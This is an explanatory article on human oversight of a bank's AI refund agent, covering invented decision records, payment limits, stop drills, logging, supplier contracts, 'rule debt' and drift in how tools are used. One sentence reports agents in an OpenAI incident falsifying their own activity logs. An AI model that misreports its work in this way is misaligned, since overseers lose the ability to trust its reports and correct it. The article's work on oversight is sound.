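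*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record about a faulty machine. The software scored a sensor fault at 0.91 and a linkage fault at 0.84. The reviewer rejected one argument for the sensor fault because its source excluded that machine's serial number, and added evidence that replacing the sensor hadn't helped. The sensor fault's score fell to −1.02, and the reviewer authorised the linkage diagnosis. The record gives a reason for each step, so a later reader can see how the reviewer changed the outcome, which they couldn't learn from an entry that reads only "approved, 14:02".

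Jarmak advises logging every proposal, including those that people rejected, changed or let expire. If the bank logged only the refunds it paid, its clerks would appear to agree with the agent every time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that agents in OpenAI's July incident falsified their own activity logs, and recommend that the system monitoring an agent write the log instead of the agent.

Full logs of refund requests will contain details of customers' illnesses, debts and bereavements. Jarmak recommends treating raw records of an agent's work as sensitive material, with restricted access and a stated retention period. When the bank deletes an entry, it also has to find any summaries or copies made from it.

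Finally, the bank needs a list of events that force a review, because the agent can change the day after a scheduled one. In *Board Oversight of AI*, an article on Oxford University's law blog, Erpenbach recommends that boards treat significant model updates, changes of provider and new links to other software as events that may reopen approval. The list helps only if the people who hear about these events know that they matter, since a supplier's notice of an update may go to someone in purchasing who just files it.

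### A completed record for the refund agent

Every name, date and figure in this record is invented.

| Entry | What the bank wrote |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Pay or refuse customers' requests for refunds of fees and charges |
| Purpose | "Return fees we charged by mistake, and waive fees where our hardship or bereavement policy allows it" |
| Operating limits | The agent pays alone up to £333. A trained clerk approves refunds above £333 and up to £500. The agent cannot pay more than £500 |
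| Daily cap | £30,000 in any 24 hours, copied from the live system on 4 January 2027 |
| Control owners | Caps and duplicate check: Imran Sadiq, payments engineer, who tests them weekly. Clerks' reviews: Beth Lowry, refunds team leader, who plants false requests every month |
| Accountable person | Carol Whitlock, head of customer service since March 2025. She can pause the agent, lower any limit and delay an update |
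| Deputy | Beth Lowry, with the same powers |
| Who can stop the agent | The duty manager on shift, at any hour, without asking anyone. At the last drill, on 12 December 2026, this took six minutes |
| Escalation triggers | Refunds of £25,000 in 24 hours, or five refusals of bereaved customers in a day. The duty manager must respond within 30 minutes |
| Expected loss | At most £12,000 a month (2% of £600,000) |
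| Expected harm to customers | Up to 25 wrongful refusals a month, about 5% of all refusals. The bank pauses automatic refusals at 50 |
| Risk accepted by | The head of customer service, on 4 January 2027, under a board decision that lets her accept expected losses of up to £15,000 a month. The compliance officer can veto the agent on legal grounds |
| Logs | The case system records every proposal and the clerk's reason for approving, changing or rejecting it. The agent cannot edit the log |
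| Events that force a review | A model update, a change to the agent's instructions, a new data source, a new refund policy, or the same trigger firing twice in a month |
| Next review | 5 July 2027. If nobody renews the record by then, a clerk must approve every payment and refusal |

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for records like this, a checkable answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A firm that has never tested its stop should admit that in the record, which they would rather read than a description of a process.

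The record has a weakness, because Beth Lowry is both the deputy and the owner of the clerks' reviews. When Carol Whitlock is away, Lowry answers for a control she runs herself. A small team may have to accept that, but the bank could ask its risk department to plant the false requests instead.

### How records go out of date

A record that is accurate when the bank signs it can be wrong six months later, even if nobody has edited it. Erpenbach describes how a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its actual role changes.

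Suppose the bank also approved an AI tool to advise clerks on disputed card payments. In January the clerks changed 120 of its 1,000 recommendations and spent about four minutes on each case. In June they changed four and spent 20 seconds on each. The register still lists the tool as advice, but its recommendations now settle nearly every dispute, and nobody decided that they should. The tool may have improved, which the bank could test by planting some wrong recommendations to see whether the clerks catch them. Even if it has, somebody needs to accept the risk of relying on it this much.

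A tool's use can also change. One of Erpenbach's examples is a firm that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them, which creates different legal risks. If the bank began using its complaint summariser to sort complaints by how strong they looked, staff might never reach those at the bottom.

Erpenbach's remedy is a "functional continuity review", a regular check that the system still shapes the decision the firm approved it for, with the same risk. The reviewer should ask the clerks what they do with the tool's output, since asking whether they followed the policy may not reveal the change. The article is a short argument without cases or data, but the experiments on automation bias make the first kind of drift plausible.

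Supplier updates are harder to notice because nobody at the bank does anything differently. The formal approval still refers to the system the bank reviewed. The bank can partly protect itself by running its 200 old requests every week, whether or not the supplier has announced a change. If an update makes the agent wrongly refuse one bereaved customer in ten, a weekly run with 20 bereavement requests has about an 88% chance of showing at least one wrong refusal. If it refuses one in 100, the chance is only 18%, so the bank would need a larger set to find rare faults.

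### Rules that nobody owns

Business rules can also go undocumented. In the bank's old refund software, changing a rule required a written request, a test and a second engineer's approval. Now anyone who can edit the agent's instructions can change the same rule by typing a sentence. These unmanaged rules add to what Hydari and Muzaffar named "rule debt", after technical debt, the future rework that programmers create when they take shortcuts.

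They expect rule debt to grow when neither a firm nor its outside supplier takes charge of the rules the firm has handed to the supplier's agent, even though the firm is still responsible for the results. One informal instruction does little harm, but a bank with 50 agents and 20 such instructions in each has 1,000 rules to find, test and compare with its official policy.

Suppose the bank's policy waives certain fees for a year after a bereavement, while the agent's instructions refer to "recently bereaved" customers. The agent might interpret "recently" as a few weeks. Both texts look sensible, and an auditor who read only the policy would think customers were getting the full year.

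Hydari and Muzaffar recommend giving every instruction that contains a rule an owner, a version history, test results, monitoring and a comparison with formal policy. They also suggest ways to measure the debt, for example by counting the undocumented instructions that compliance audits uncover and the agents' decisions that have no policy owner. For the bereavement rule, the bank could go further and move the 12-month limit back into ordinary code, so that the agent judges only the parts of a request that need judgement.

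### What supplier contracts have to cover

The head of customer service can tell her own staff to delay a change, but she has no authority over the supplier's engineers. The bank has to get that authority through its contract with the supplier.

Hydari and Muzaffar argue that what a contract can transfer to a supplier depends on how easily the buyer can check the work and whether responsibility for it can move at all. If a supplier's software reads amounts from a standard form, the bank can compare a sample with the forms and the supplier can guarantee an error rate. But checking a decision to refuse a bereaved customer takes judgement, and the bank remains responsible to the customer and the FCA whatever the contract's terms. The supplier can agree to reimburse the bank's losses, but it can't take over the bank's regulatory duties.

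The contract should therefore give the named person information and powers she would otherwise lack. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends considering stronger rights to be notified of model updates, and exit plans for firms that depend on a single AI platform. The terms for the refund agent might look like this, again with invented figures.

| What the bank does not control | What the contract provides | What the bank still has to do |
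|---|---|---|
| When the model changes | 30 days' notice, and the right to keep the old version until testing ends | Run the old requests and act on the results |
| Faults the supplier discovers | Notice within 24 hours | Decide whether to stop the agent |
| The supplier's records | Access for the bank and its auditors | Keep its own logs |
| Companies the supplier relies on | Notice of their changes too | Record the dependence in the register |
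| The supplier's future | Six months' help with moving to another supplier | Keep a workable plan for handling refunds by hand |

Notices should go to the head of customer service as well as to the department that signed the contract. Otherwise the operations department could know about an update for a month before she reads about it in a newspaper.

A small bank may not get these terms from a large AI company. It could use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, run its tests daily instead of weekly, or lower the amount the agent can pay alone. It could also choose another supplier. If it goes ahead anyway, it should record in the risk acceptance that the supplier can change the model without notice.

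### Testing whether the record is true

A complete and recent record can still be false. Jarmak cites a 2022 study by Green that compared 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms with research on how people work with computers. The study concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies asked.

One easy test is to ask each named person separately what they can stop. Jarmak suggests asking who could have changed or stopped a particular action at each stage, who could reverse it, and what happens if that person is unavailable. The approach draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, which revealed gaps between what the users expected the car to do and what it did.

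At the bank, the head of customer service might answer that the duty manager can stop the agent at any time, while the duty manager might think she needs permission. The payments engineer might know that the switch blocks new requests but lets queued payments go out. Nobody would discover either problem by reading the record.

A drill tests the same powers in practice. Jarmak recommends using the person's everyday login, because a demonstration by an administrator would show only that administrators can stop the agent. The bank should run the drill on a realistic copy of the system, preferably at an awkward time such as Saturday night. The drill should also test expired approvals, missing services and other routes to the payment tool. According to the roundtable write-up, a firm also needs to test what happens to half-finished work when an agent fails.

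The drill also shows how much a slow response would cost. On an ordinary day the agent pays out about £14 a minute, so a 40-minute delay costs less than £600 even if every payment is wrong. But a fault that floods it with requests could use up the whole £30,000 cap in that time.

The bank can use time per approval and override rates to check the clerks' reviews. Suppose clerks review 100 refunds a month between £333 and £500. The £333 threshold is based on each review taking 12 minutes, or 20 hours a month. If the logged time is two hours, the clerks are spending an average of 72 seconds on each refund, and the bank has no reason to believe they catch 60% of the errors.

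The bank can use the same assumptions to predict how often clerks should correct the agent. If 2% of the refunds are wrong and clerks catch 60% of those, they should correct about 1.2 a month. A month with no corrections proves little, because it would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Over a year, clerks should make about 14 corrections, and the chance of none is less than one in a million. If a year passes without any, the bank should conclude that the agent makes far fewer mistakes than it assumed or that the clerks are missing them. It can find out which by planting errors and checking whether the clerks catch them.

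The case for these tests rests more on logic than on proof that they work. Jarmak grades the research behind her own recommendations, and she doesn't rate any of the support for testing approval steps or for matching responsibility to control as strong. She advises against borrowing a pass mark from another organisation. The bank should decide beforehand which results would invalidate the record, such as finding that a duty manager can't stop the agent. It should repeat the drill whenever permissions change, and make sure the record still matches what it told its insurer.

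### Could the record be used against the bank?

A cautious lawyer might advise the bank to write down much less. In the record, the bank says it expects to wrongly refuse up to 25 customers a month, and a claimant's lawyer would want to quote that in court. The head of customer service might also feel safer with no record, because the regulator has to prove that she didn't take reasonable steps. Staff may also keep their notes bland if they expect a court to read them.

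But the refusals would be just as easy to prove with an empty file, because customers will have kept their refusal letters and the bank will have payment data and emails. The bank would lose its explanation of why it acted as it did. Noon argues that investigators start by tracing who raised a risk, who had oversight and who signed off the output. If the bank hasn't recorded who was responsible, responsibility may fall on whoever is present when investigators ask.

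Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that reviewers should judge a decision by how it was made, not by how it turned out. Reviewers should check whether people disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critics alone. People could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not to defend ignoring a warning without giving a reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging only results leads some surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down.

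Suppose a complaints handler warns in February that the agent seems harsh towards bereaved customers. The manager writes that she ran the 20 bereavement requests, found no errors and will repeat the test in two weeks. If a serious fault emerges in June, that note should help her show the FCA that she took reasonable steps. It may help the bank less if customers sue, because a court could still order compensation for a mistake made despite reasonable care.

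The lawyer is right that a record will hurt a bank that logs a warning and then does nothing, but customers and regulators would see this as a good reason to require one. The worry about bland notes is also fair. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing only a summary of each decision and letting an independent supervisor hold the evidence and the names of those who objected. The refund bank could give that job to internal audit, so that a junior clerk can challenge the head of customer service without her learning who objected.
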